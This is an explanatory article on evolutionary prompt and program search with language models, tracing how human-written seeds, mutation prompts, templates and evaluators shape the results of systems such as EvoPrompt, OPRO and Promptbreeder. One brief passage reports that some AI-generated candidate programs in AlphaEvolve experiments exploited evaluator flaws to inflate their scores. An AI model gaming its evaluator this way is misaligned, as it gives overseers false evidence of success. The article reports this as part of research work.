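# Human-written prompts in evolutionary search with language models: what they contribute and whether the search is self-improvement

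## How evolutionary search with a language model works, and what people write into it

Evolutionary search with a language model automatically improves a text by trial and selection. A computer program keeps a set of candidate texts and scores each one. It gives some of the better ones to a language model, asks for new versions, scores those, and repeats the process. In some systems, such as Promptbreeder, EvoPrompt and OPRO (all 2023), the candidates are prompts, the instructions that people put before a question to get better answers from a model. In others, such as FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), the candidates are computer programs. These two systems, both from Google DeepMind, have found programs that improve on known results in mathematics.

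No person writes the final prompt or program that the search produces, so some researchers call the process self-improvement. In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) describe their system as self-referential and self-improving. But people write the starting text, the request for new versions, and the scoring code, so some of what looks self-generated in the result came from what they wrote. To measure how much, we first need to identify where human-written text enters the search.

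### One round of the search

Suppose someone wants a language model to do better on arithmetic word problems. She writes a task-prompt, "Solve the problem," which is the instruction that goes before each question and the text that the search will try to improve. She collects 100 problems with known answers and writes a script that counts how many the model gets right. With her first prompt, the model gets 61 right.

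Next she writes a mutation-prompt, an instruction for changing a task-prompt: "Rewrite the instruction below so that it leads to fewer mistakes." The search program sends both texts to a model and gets back "Solve the problem and write out each step", which scores 70. A second request returns "Answer the problem quickly and clearly" (57), and a third returns "Solve the problem, then check the result another way" (68). The program drops the lowest-scoring prompt and sends the other two back to the model with the same mutation-prompt. One of the next variants combines writing out the steps with checking the result, and scores 74. After a few dozen rounds, the best task-prompt may be a paragraph that no person wrote.

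In this field, "Solve the problem" is called a seed, a candidate that someone supplies before the search starts. The script and its 100 problems form the evaluator. An operator is any procedure that makes a new candidate from old ones. The meta-prompt is the whole text that the program sends the model to get a new candidate. The search space is the set of candidates that the set-up allows and the evaluator can score.

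These scores are noisy. A prompt that gets 70% of such problems right in the long run will often score 65 or 75 on one batch of 100, so the gap between 70 and 68 is almost no evidence that one prompt is better than the other, and selection keeps lucky prompts along with good ones.

Systems differ in how they choose survivors. Promptbreeder draws two candidates, compares their scores on a random batch of 100 questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. The search in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) draws parents from the top fifth of the population, favouring higher scores, then removes duplicates and cuts the population back to a fixed size. Searches over programs use the same scheme with a different evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluator that runs each program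 and grades the mathematical object it builds, for instance by counting the edges of a graph.

### Where language-model operators came from

Evolutionary algorithms are decades older than language models. Their classical operators make blind edits, such as flipping a bit or replacing a branch of a program with a random one. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) points out that such edits take almost no compute, so a classical search can make millions of them. A call to a language model takes much more compute, so each one has to contribute more to the search.

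In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Joel Lehman and colleagues used a language model as the mutation operator. They argued that a model trained on code, including records of successive changes to code, can approximate the edits a human programmer is likely to make. They tested it on Python programs that build simulated walking robots, and with 1,024,000 evaluations per run the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones. The human-written text is short. Three commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change, served as mutation instructions, and the search picked among them with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The researchers also wrote four seed programs by hand, each biased towards different robots, and chose the code interface for describing a robot after preliminary experiments.

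### The operator as a probability distribution

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling program draws one. The same request can therefore yield a different variant each time, and the natural description of the operator is a conditional distribution:

p(new candidate | old candidates, instruction, model)

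or, in symbols, p(x′ | X, I, M). Here I covers all the human wording in the meta-prompt, and M covers the model together with its sampling settings. If the new candidate consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each tᵢ given X, I and the tokens before it.

*Language Model Crossover* (Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) uses a shorter form, x ~ g(X), and calls the operation mutation when X holds one parent and crossover when it holds several. Here g includes the instruction and the model without naming them. *EvoX* (2026) represents the instruction separately. A new candidate depends on a parent, the kind of change the prompt requests, and optionally other candidates as inspiration. Writing out all the conditions is useful because a designer can change each one independently.

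This lets us distinguish human priors from model priors. Suppose the designer of the arithmetic search suspects that most errors come from mixed units, and adds "Say something about units" to her mutation-prompt. Variants that mention units become common. A human prior is knowledge or a preference that a designer puts into the set-up and that makes some candidates more likely than others. Suppose instead that she asks only for "a variant", and the model keeps proposing that the solver work step by step because such advice was frequent in its training text. That tendency is a model prior. The human prior enters through I and, by way of the seeds, through X. After the first round, X also contains the model's own earlier output, so the two priors are mixed from then on.

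Changing one condition at a time separates the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the model. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) tried 50 wordings of a single instruction line while keeping the model and the rest of the template fixed. They then tested four of those wordings on seven models. Both the wording and the model made a large difference to how varied the resulting programs were.

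Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to search for a formula that fits a data set. Their prompt held one introductory sentence and seven formulas from the current population, and the model continued the list. The starting formulas, or seeds, came from 113 well-known benchmark formulas, so either the seeds or the model could have accounted for a good result. The researchers gave the same seeds to gplearn, a standard tool with classical operators, and it did no better than without them. When they kept the seeds but replaced Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, with the general-purpose Pythia, the results got worse. This suggests that the method's modest edge over gplearn came from the model's prior, but the evidence is limited to one data set and ten runs per set-up.

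Galactica's training text contains many equations that people wrote, so the model prior is human in origin too. Those equations reached the search through the model's training, and nobody designing the search put them into the prompt. But the researchers picked Galactica because of what it had been trained on, so to that extent the choice of M also carries a human prior.

The effects of the designer's prior and the model's prior depend on each other, so their shares of a result should not be expected to add up to 100%. The instruction "Say something about units" has an effect only because training has tied those words to certain rewrites; the sentence would have no effect on a classical operator. An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component and measures the change, can show what happens when one text replaces another under a given model, but not that 30% of a result comes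 from the designer and 70% from the model.

### Where people write into the loop

Besides the seeds and mutation instructions, people write the template around them, which is the fixed part of the meta-prompt and contains labels, format rules and sometimes worked examples. Even a label can guide the model. Promptbreeder includes the string "INSTRUCTION MUTANT:" so that the model will continue with a new instruction. A worked example can give more guidance. In *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (2026), the template that requests a small change of hypothesis shows the model a change from "types of plants" to "woody plants", with bush, hedge and thicket as words to try. By including this example, the designer largely decides how big the change should be, which the word "small" alone would leave to the model.

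Searches over programs often also have a skeleton, which is code that people write and the search doesn't change, except for some part inside it. Before writing the skeleton, people decide what a candidate is. Georgiev and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve looks for a good graph by varying programs that generate graphs, rather than varying the graphs directly as a traditional search would. They suggest that this may act as a strong prior for simplicity and structure, because many elegant objects can be generated by short programs and most ugly ones can't. If so, the choice of format is one of the most important human contributions to these results, though it isn't part of any prompt.

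The evaluator, or verifier, defines success, and Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of verifier significantly influenced their results. Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, report that some candidate programs exploited flaws in the evaluator, raising their scores by returning an unexpected type of value. AlphaEvolve cannot alter its evaluator, so the person running the search has to fix such flaws.

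People make those repairs, and many other decisions, between runs. Bäuerle and colleagues distinguish the inner loop, in which the system generates and scores candidates automatically, from an outer loop in which experts look at the results and change the problem. They followed 11 mathematicians who created more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Many of the mathematicians' aims became definite only as they worked. Promptbreeder's design shows signs of a similar process. In preliminary experiments, its designers found that the model mostly copied entries when given a list of prompts with their scores, so one of the final operators leaves the scores out. Another lists the prompts from worst to best under a heading that gives the opposite order, because the false heading seemed to produce more varied prompts.

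Authorship is sometimes unclear because a model writes the text but a person's preferences shape it. Gurkan and colleagues had ChatGPT write their 50 instruction lines, but they sent it a long, specific request that included "exploratory modifications" as a phrase to consider, and one of the resulting lines contains that phrase. AlphaEvolve's interface has an assistant that drafts the initial program and evaluator from a user's description, and the system's developers wrote their own experience into the assistant's prompt.

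### Why a headline result shows only some of this

A headline result is usually a score, perhaps printed with the winning prompt or program. The seed may appear as the baseline, and the evaluator appears as the name of a benchmark. The mutation instruction is missing, because the winning text does not contain the request that produced it. For example, a reader who sees the prompt "write out each step, then check the result" cannot tell that someone had asked for fewer mistakes. Readers also cannot see the runs that people disliked and replaced unless somebody reports them. Comparing systems does little to show what each human-written part contributed, since two systems tend to differ in seeds, instructions, templates and number of model calls all at once.

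*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* treats prompt wording as part of the reproducible method and prints its prompts in full, which is the right standard. Reporting hours of preparation is a poor substitute, because a sentence written in a minute can change the direction of a search that runs for several days. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve usually takes a few hours or less, which is good evidence that the tool is convenient but not that the prompts contribute little.

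### What it means to constrain a search

Under plain sampling, an instruction constrains the model only in a weak sense. It shifts probability from some texts to others, making the disfavoured ones improbable. Any text that fits within the length limit remains possible, because the softmax, the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero.

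Many systems use truncated sampling instead. At each step, top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens and sets the probability of the rest to zero, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, such as 0.95. If a candidate needs a token that has been excluded, no number of samples from the same prompt will produce it. A different instruction or parent can make that token likely enough to be kept. Wording therefore matters more under truncation, because it can determine whether an output is possible at all.

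Code outside the model can exclude candidates as well. The template used by Gurkan and colleagues tells the model to write programs with only certain commands, which makes violations rarer. A script then rejects any program that breaks the rule and sends it back for repair. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) forbade several textbook mechanisms during the search in order to find unfamiliar learning algorithms. Enforcing such a ban takes a filter, because an instruction in the prompt only makes the textbook answer less likely.

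A change that a model could write may still be too improbable to find in practice. Suppose the useful change to the arithmetic prompt is a line about converting units, and the model writes such a line with probability q on each try. Over n independent tries, the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001 and n = 2,000, that is about 86%. With q = 0.000001 and the same n, it is about 0.2%, and reaching 86% would take about two million tries. A hint that raises q from 0.000001 to 0.001 therefore makes success likely within 2,000 tries, even though the model could have written the line without it.

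Budgets in this range are realistic. Georgiev and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which FunSearch needs millions of samples from its model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. Promptbreeder pairs off its population of 50 in each of 20 to 30 generations and makes one replacement per pair, so a run allows only about 500 to 750 replacements. With that many, even the one-in-a-thousand change has only a 39% to 53% chance of appearing.

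Real searches depart from this arithmetic because their tries are not independent. If the model keeps producing the same few variants, 2,000 requests may amount to far fewer distinct attempts. Selection, on the other hand, can reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose an improvement takes two steps, each with a probability of 0.001 per try. If the evaluator gives credit for the first step alone, the program keeps that step and starts every later try from it, so the search needs about 2,000 tries on average. Without that credit, both steps would have to occur in the same try, which would take about a million tries on average.

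## EvoPrompt and OPRO: one human-written instruction, never changed

EvoPrompt and OPRO both appeared in September 2023. Each searches for a better task-prompt using a single instruction that its designers wrote in advance. The candidate prompts change from round to round, but the instruction for producing them stays the same. Fernando and colleagues, whose Promptbreeder also varies its mutation-prompts, consider the fixed instruction a weakness of both systems.

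The two instructions have little in common. EvoPrompt's instruction describes how to combine and alter existing prompts but contains no information about the task. OPRO's instruction gives the model a scored list of earlier attempts and a few example problems, and has it write a text that scores higher without specifying how.

### EvoPrompt's two procedures

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, turned two classical algorithms into English instructions. The simpler one is a genetic algorithm. The search program draws two parent prompts, giving each prompt i in the population a chance proportional to its score s:

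P(i) = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N)

In a single request, the program then asks the model to combine phrases from the parents into a child prompt (crossover) and change some of the child's wording (mutation). Once the program has ten children, it pools them with the ten existing prompts and keeps the best ten of the twenty.

The other algorithm, differential evolution, normally works on lists of numbers. It takes a vector a, adds a scaled difference between two others to get y = a + F(b − c), mixes y with the current vector x, and keeps the mixture if it beats x. Nobody can subtract one prompt from another, so the instruction imitates the arithmetic in four steps:

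1. Find the parts in which two randomly chosen prompts differ.
2. Mutate only those parts.
3. Work the mutated parts into the best prompt found so far.
4. Cross the result with the prompt whose turn it is to face a challenger.

The program keeps the challenger or the incumbent, whichever scores higher. Step 2 contains a human prior. Guo and colleagues reasoned that the prompts in the population are the best found so far, so the wording they share is probably helping and should stay. The same rule keeps any bad wording that all the seeds share.

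Both versions begin with a worked example that applies every step to sample prompts. The example can clarify what "mutate" leaves unspecified, such as how much to change and how long the child prompt should be. Guo and colleagues kept the example in all their ablations, so its effect is unknown.

EvoPrompt keeps a population of ten prompts. For classification tasks, the researchers took widely used instructions from earlier publications, then paraphrased and rewrote them. For summarising and simplifying text, they collected published instructions and added others, some written by hand and some by GPT-3.5, to make ten. They chose these starting prompts to "leverage the wisdom of humans". The search then ran for ten rounds and tried only about 100 new prompts. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a change that the model writes once in a thousand tries has about a 10% chance of appearing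 in such a run, so a search this short depends on starting prompts that are already close to good ones.

With GPT-3.5 writing the prompts and Alpaca-7b, a small open model, answering the questions, EvoPrompt raised average accuracy on seven classification tasks from 71.07% with hand-written instructions to 76.25% with a genetic algorithm and 77.05% with differential evolution. The largest gain was in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the manual instruction scored 49.75%, about chance, and differential evolution averaged 75.55%. The best prompt for that task starts "Construct input-output pairs to demonstrate the subjectivity of reviews and opinions" and continues similarly for several lines. A person would be unlikely to ask for a classification this way, so on this task the loop of variation and scoring clearly added something that wasn't in the seed prompts.

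### What happens when the steps or the seeds change

Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the differential-evolution instruction one at a time. They tested each version on the subjectivity task and on text simplification, with three runs per version. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Version of the instruction | Subjectivity (accuracy) | Simplification (SARI score) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.55 (2.26) | 46.21 (0.27) |
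| Mutate all of both prompts, not only the differences | 69.87 (0.82) | 45.73 (0.45) |
| Use a random prompt in step 3, not the best one | 69.82 (2.47) | 45.89 (0.37) |
| Leave out step 3 | 69.07 (4.21) | 45.90 (0.23) |

So a sentence or two of human text added about six points on one task and about half a point or less on the other. The subjectivity figure probably overstates the design's benefit, because the researchers chose that task for the test after seeing differential evolution beat the genetic algorithm on it. How the program selects parents mattered less. On SST-5, which asks for one of five sentiment labels for a film review, the genetic algorithm scored 49.91% with selection by score and 48.67% with random selection.

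The EvoPrompt paper also tested seeds of different quality on SST-5, taken from a ranked pool of prompts written by people and GPT-3.5. Starting from the ten worst, the genetic algorithm reached 47.80% and differential evolution 48.64%. Starting from ten random ones, they reached 49.34% and 50.03%, and from the ten best, 49.62% and 49.61%. Picking the best seeds was therefore no better overall than picking at random, while starting from the worst lowered the score by one or two points. A published human prompt for SST-5 scores 48.64% with no search, so searching from the worst seeds at best matched it. The prompts in the pool were presumably all written for this task, so the experiment compares better and worse descriptions of the task and doesn't test seeds that don't describe it.

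The results on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, suggest that the seed prompts shaped the winning ones. Guo and colleagues used the same ten seeds for every task, and several winning prompts share wording. In one task the model has to pick the funniest edit of a film or band name, and the winner was "Break down a math task into smaller sections and solve each one." The winners for counting objects and for working out the order of seven objects also mention a math task. Three more, for dates, word sorting and coloured objects, recommend working like a detective. GPT-3.5 may simply tend to produce these phrases, but the shared seeds are the more likely source. EvoPrompt's instruction contains no example problems, so the model that rewrote the prompts had no information showing that "math" was out of place. The average score still rose from 71.49% with "Let's think step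 by step" to 75.03% with differential evolution, though every question also came with three worked solutions that made the task clear to the answering model.

### OPRO's meta-prompt

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, built OPRO, short for Optimization by PROmpting, at Google DeepMind. They call the model that writes prompts the optimizer and the model that answers questions the scorer. For GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, the meta-prompt has five parts in this order:

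1. A statement that some texts with scores follow, sorted from lowest to highest, and that higher is better.
2. The 20 best instructions so far, each with its accuracy rounded to a whole number.
3. An explanation of how the new text will work: it takes the place of a marker in each problem, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the given one.
4. Three problems drawn at random from the training set, with their answers and with the marker in position.
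5. An order to write a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible, in square brackets.

Only the scored list and the three problems change during a run. At each step the program sends the meta-prompt eight times, scores the eight replies, and updates the list. A full run of 200 steps yields up to 1,600 candidates, sixteen times as many as EvoPrompt.

The fixed sentences stay the same within a run, but Yang and colleagues changed them between models because different optimizer models worked best with different styles of meta-prompt. For a version of Google's PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning (the extra training that makes a model follow requests), they cut the text to one sentence about the goal and a scored list for the model to continue. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they added that the instruction should be concise, effective and generally applicable. Length still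 depended more on the model than on the human wording. The GPT models wrote long, detailed instructions, while the instruction-tuned PaLM model, which wasn't asked to be concise, wrote short ones.

### One run, from "Let's solve the problem" to a deep breath

The best-known OPRO run used the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L as optimizer and the untuned version as scorer. It evaluated each instruction on a fixed sample of 3.5% of the training set, about 260 problems. The table shows some of the large improvements that Yang and colleagues single out, and the instruction that ended up best.

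| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

The meta-prompt settled much of this in advance. It placed the text at the very start of the answer, because an untuned model continues a text and isn't trained to follow commands. A usable candidate therefore had to read like the opening of an answer. The set-up also required the same text for every problem, with no worked solutions. The search could change only the wording and, within reason, the length.

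The seed partly determined the form of the instructions that followed. When GPT-3.5 started from an empty string, many of its instructions were commands or questions that belong before a problem rather than at the start of an answer. When it started from "Let's solve the problem", most were plain statements that could start an answer. The untuned PaLM 2-L, starting from an empty string and "The answer is", mostly produced other openings for an answer, such as "Here you go:" and "Let's do it:". "Let's do it:" scored 75.1%.

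But the phrase "step-by-step" in the winning instruction did not come from the seed. Researchers had made "Let's think step by step" famous in 2022, and the optimizer's training data very likely included it. When Yang and colleagues started another experiment from an empty string, both "solve the problem" and "step by step" appeared among the candidates by step 5, though they had supplied neither phrase. This looks like a clear case of a model prior.

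The human-written text and the model were not enough without the feedback loop. Yang and colleagues asked the same optimizer for 50 instructions at once, giving it the same fixed sentences, example problems and seed, but no record of attempts beyond the seed. The best of the 50 was still the seed, which scored 60.8% on the test set. The full procedure had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 76.3%, after about as many candidates. This is the most useful comparison in the OPRO experiments for judging what each part contributed, because only the feedback differs.

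With the same scorer, "Let's think step by step." gets 71.8% on the test set and "Let's solve the problem together." gets 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines them, gets 49.4%. Probably no one could have predicted these scores from the wording. A designer's sense of a good prompt is a poor guide here, so the search needs the evaluator to measure which prompts work.

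The size of the headline gain depends on the scorer as much as on the search. Untuned PaLM 2-L gets 34.0% with no instruction, so a good opening phrase could add a lot. With text-bison, an instruction-tuned model, as scorer, the empty string already gets 56.8%, the best human-written baseline 65.6%, and OPRO's best instruction 68.5%. The "deep breath" instruction also had only a small advantage in another group's test. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 59.33% on MultiArith, another set of maths problems, against 58.00% for "Let's think step by step." In Yang and colleagues' own MultiArith test with PaLM 2-L, it led by almost ten points. These results are about particular models of 2023, which newer ones have since replaced, and the prompts are now mainly of historical interest.

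### Changing one part of OPRO's meta-prompt

Yang and colleagues tested the main parts of the meta-prompt on GSM8K and on a task of judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, with three runs per setting.

Sorting the list from worst to best led to higher final accuracy and faster progress than sorting it from best to worst or shuffling it. The OPRO paper suggests that a model imitates whatever is near the end of its prompt, so the best examples should come last. Removing the scores while keeping the order made the results worse. Scored lists worked less well in Promptbreeder, so the value of showing scores seems to depend on the rest of the prompt.

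Removing the example problems also made the results worse. Using ten problems was not reliably better than using three, and it made the prompt longer, which may draw the model's attention away from the list of attempts. Replacing random problems with ones that earlier instructions had got wrong made little difference.

The starting instruction hardly mattered when text-bison was the scorer. Runs from an empty string, from "Solve the following problem." and from a pair of such sentences ended with similar accuracies and styles. It did matter when the untuned PaLM 2-L was the scorer. Runs from "Let's think step by step." stayed ahead of the others throughout, and runs from "Let's solve the problem." beat runs from an empty string for the first 30 steps. The runs from an empty string also produced good phrases early, but they lagged because the list took longer to fill with good instructions,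 and until then the model was still imitating bad ones.

Tang and colleagues made a similar comparison across optimizers, on four Big-Bench Hard tasks with Llama-2-7b-chat or GPT-3.5 answering the questions. Adding past prompts to the meta-prompt, chosen for their similarity to the current one, raised accuracy by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Asking the optimizer to reflect on why the current prompt had failed lowered accuracy in all 15 settings tested, by up to 2.1 points. Asking it to write a new prompt instead of modifying the current one added half a point or less. Accuracy was therefore fairly similar across quite different meta-prompts when GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was the optimizer.

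### Generic, misleading and empty starting prompts

Yang and colleagues also ran EvoPrompt's instructions from the seeds "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", which contain no information about the task. GPT-3.5 wrote the new prompts. On GSM8K, OPRO improved the prompts steadily, while both versions of EvoPrompt made them worse. With seeds that named the task, such as "Solve the sports understanding problem.", EvoPrompt's differential evolution improved the prompts, but less smoothly than OPRO. The researchers attribute EvoPrompt's weaker results to the lack of example problems in its instruction, which leaves the seeds as the optimizer's only source of information about the task.

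That explanation fits the stray "math task" in EvoPrompt's Big-Bench Hard prompts. But the test is harsh, because it comes from the designers of a rival method and gives EvoPrompt two seeds instead of the ten its own designers used. Crossing two short, bland sentences produces little variety. EvoPrompt did make progress on Big-Bench Hard from seeds that were not specific to any task, so the safer conclusion is that it needs either informative seeds or a varied set of them.

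Example problems in the meta-prompt reduce this dependence but don't eliminate it. The meta-prompt in Tang and colleagues' optimizer, GPO, includes three example problems and a scored list of past prompts. They ran GPO from eleven starting prompts, with GPT-3.5 writing new prompts and Llama-2-7b-chat answering the problems. Each of the "instructive", "misleading" and "irrelevant" rows below is an average over three starting prompts.

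| Starting prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 31.25 | 43.75 |
| Instructive, e.g. "Let's think about this logically." | 32.29 | 41.80 |
| Misleading, e.g. "Don't think. Just feel." | 27.43 | 38.95 |
| Irrelevant, e.g. "Abrakadabra!" | 30.09 | 36.11 |
| Empty | 32.46 | 39.02 |

All eleven runs improved on their seeds, but their final scores ranged from 34.89% to 44.40%. That spread of almost ten points is several times larger than the one Tang and colleagues got from changing parts of the meta-prompt. The starting score also predicts the final one poorly. Asking the model to think step by step "but reach an incorrect answer" gave the lowest starting score, 26.22%, but a final score of 41.15%. That prompt contains useful vocabulary and its harmful half is easy to delete, whereas a remark about the weather contains nothing the optimizer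 can use. The ranking of the rows is unreliable because each row has three prompts with widely different results. GPO also limits how many words may change in one step, which probably keeps its prompts closer to the seed than OPRO's.

Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025) addressed EvoPrompt's weakness in *CAPO*. Their optimizer keeps EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm and adds a description of the task to the crossover and mutation instructions. They report that this makes the search "generally" robust to the quality of the initial prompts. If so, the human knowledge that EvoPrompt took from the seeds is now in the fixed instruction. All these systems get their information about the task from something people prepared: the seeds in EvoPrompt, solved problems in OPRO, and a written description in CAPO.

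### The same meta-prompt with a weaker model

*Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) tested OPRO on GSM8K with smaller models, using the same model as optimizer and scorer. It compared OPRO with two simple baselines: the phrase "Let's think step by step", and the same phrase after two solved problems.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | With two solved problems | OPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
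| LLaMa-2-7b | 24.26 | 24.87 | 29.81 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.52 | 38.13 | 32.13 |
| LLaMa-2-13b | 32.75 | 37.15 | 31.24 |
| LLaMa-2-70b | 39.35 | 48.67 | 27.98 |
| Gemini-Pro | 71.29 | 69.67 | 76.92 |

Only Gemini-Pro and, surprisingly, the smallest LLaMa did better with OPRO than with the plain phrase. For the other three models, 100 rounds of search produced instructions that did worse than that phrase, which had already been published. The best instruction found for both the 7b and the 70b model was "The correlation is present", which has nothing to do with solving maths problems. When Zhang and colleagues prompted LLaMa-2-13b to improve a pair of numbers, given earlier pairs and their values, it output a message saying that gradient descent wasn't working and requesting help.

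They conclude that small models can't optimise their own prompts. Optimisation does fail below a certain level of ability, but model size doesn't explain this well, since the 70b model lost the most and the 7b model gained. Because the same model wrote and used the prompts, the table also doesn't show which of the two it did badly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote the prompts under OPRO's method, and Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 31.25% to 42.14% on their four tasks. A small model can therefore benefit from a better prompt, which suggests that the small models' problem was writing prompts, though the benchmarks differ.

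Zhang and colleagues then reworded the fixed sentences, still using LLaMa-2-13b. Yang and colleagues' original wording led to 31.24%. ChatGPT's three rewordings of it led to 22.82%, 17.59% and 10.39%, and one of the winning instructions was "Congratulations! You're a math genius!" The 21-point range is much larger than the differences of two or three points in Tang and colleagues' comparisons.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the four texts also contain different sample instructions, with made-up or borrowed scores, that act as seeds. The text that offered "Now find the answer." led to "Now, let's try another problem:", and the text that offered "The numeric answer to this question is:" led to "The precise answer is". Those samples probably account for some of the 21 points. Zhang and colleagues also report only one figure per text, with no measure of spread.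 Even the best of the four gave a result below the 32.75% that "Let's think step by step" scored, so better human wording improved the weak optimizer's results but did not make it worth running.

Among stronger models, using a more capable optimizer helped surprisingly little. Tang and colleagues paired six optimization methods with five answering models and ran each pair once with GPT-3.5 as the optimizer and once with GPT-4. They write that GPT-4 consistently finds better prompts, but it did better in 23 of the 30 pairs, never by more than 2.3 points, and worse in the other seven. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments with PaLM 2-L as scorer, GPT-4's best prompt scored 74.5%, below GPT-3.5's 78.5% and the lowest of the four optimizers, though the GPT and PaLM models had differently worded meta-prompts.

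The choice of method had an effect of similar size. With the optimizer and the answering model held fixed, the six methods differed by 2.4 to 5.4 points. GPO was best in every case, but Tang and colleagues had chosen its parts using the same four tasks. The other five methods differed by 0.9 to 2.9 points.

The optimizer's strength thus seems to matter mainly up to a threshold. The model has to be able to read a list of scored attempts and write a sensible reply, and when it couldn't, no wording tried in these experiments made up for it. Above that threshold, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 or rearranging the meta-prompt changed results by a few points, while the choice of starting prompt could change them by more. The experiments used models from 2023 and 2024 on short reasoning tasks, so they can't rule out that a stronger optimizer would need less help from its starting prompt.

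### What CAPO still fixes by hand

Two years later, in CAPO, Zehle and colleagues shortened EvoPrompt's instructions considerably and removed requests for a "better prompt". Such a request assumes that the model can predict which prompts will score well, but scores often follow no pattern that it could use. CAPO also lets the search choose worked examples to go with each instruction. On GSM8K with Llama-3.3-70B, the best initial prompt scored 43.8%, EvoPrompt's genetic algorithm raised that to 53.8%, and CAPO reached 79.2%. The CAPO prompt includes two worked examples, and the paper's ablations indicate that examples matter a great deal, so the new wording explains only part of the gain.

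In CAPO, the user still supplies the task description, labelled data and a set of initial instructions, which are either hand-written or generated beforehand by another method. The crossover and mutation instructions are fixed, as in EvoPrompt. People also choose the population size, the maximum number of worked examples, the penalty for long prompts, and the confidence level at which the program drops a candidate early to save evaluations. The length penalty enforces a human preference that was previously expressed in the wording of the prompt. OPRO asked the GPT models to be concise and still got long instructions, whereas CAPO subtracts points for length, so selection favours shorter prompts whether or not the model complies. Other optimisers also search over their own instructions.

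## Promptbreeder: tracing the evolved prompts back to the seed lists

Promptbreeder, an early optimiser of this kind, stores a mutation-prompt alongside its task-prompts and has the model rewrite both, so the search can in principle replace its designers' instructions. Fernando and colleagues print both the starting texts and the winning prompts, so readers can compare them. Much of the winning text repeats the starting texts with little or no change, but the largest gain came from a one-word prompt that isn't among the starting texts.

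### Two levels of rewriting

Fernando and colleagues write the change of a task-prompt as

P′ = LLM(M + P)

where P is the old task-prompt, M is a mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins two strings. The model receives the joined text, and its continuation becomes the new task-prompt P′. A mutation-prompt changes in the same way:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is the hyper-mutation prompt, "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:". The search has no third level to rewrite H, so H stays fixed.

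Each member of the population holds two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. To answer a question, the model first writes a continuation of the question and the first task-prompt. It then receives that continuation, the second task-prompt, and an ending the designers wrote for the dataset, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". In the few-shot version, each member also holds a few worked solutions that led to correct answers.

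Nobody supplies the initial task-prompts directly. The designers wrote a one-sentence description of each problem, and the program builds a request from four parts:

1. A random thinking style, which is a short sentence naming a general way to approach a problem, such as "Let's think step by step."
2. A random mutation-prompt, such as "Make a variant of the prompt."
3. The label "INSTRUCTION:" and the problem description. For GSM8K this is "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral".
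4. The label "INSTRUCTION MUTANT:".

The model's continuation becomes a task-prompt. The program requests two continuations for each member of the population and stores the mutation-prompt with them. Early task-prompts for GSM8K include "Draw a diagram representing the problem" and "Do NOT use words to write your answer".

After that, the tournament described in the first section selects only on the accuracy of the task-prompts. A mutation-prompt survives when the task-prompts stored with it win, whether or not it helped produce them.

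This leaves little evidence for selecting among mutation-prompts. Even a run of 2,000 evaluations makes only about 1,000 replacements. For each replacement, the program picks one of nine operators with equal probability, and three of the nine apply a mutation-prompt to a single task-prompt. Mutation-prompts are therefore applied this way about 330 times, or about seven times per member in a population of 50.

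### The seed lists

The paper lists 39 thinking styles and 56 mutation-prompts. Most of the thinking styles are general questions, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?" Number 38 is the familiar "Let's think step by step". The mutation-prompts range from plain requests for detailed advice to "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The two lists allow 2,184 pairings for each problem description. The printed list of mutation-prompts may be incomplete, because the paper's example, "Make a variant of the prompt", isn't on it.

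The 2023 version of the paper doesn't identify who wrote the seeds. In the 2024 conference version, Fernando and colleagues state that both sets "were hand-designed", which could mean that people wrote every line or that they chose some lines from a model's output.

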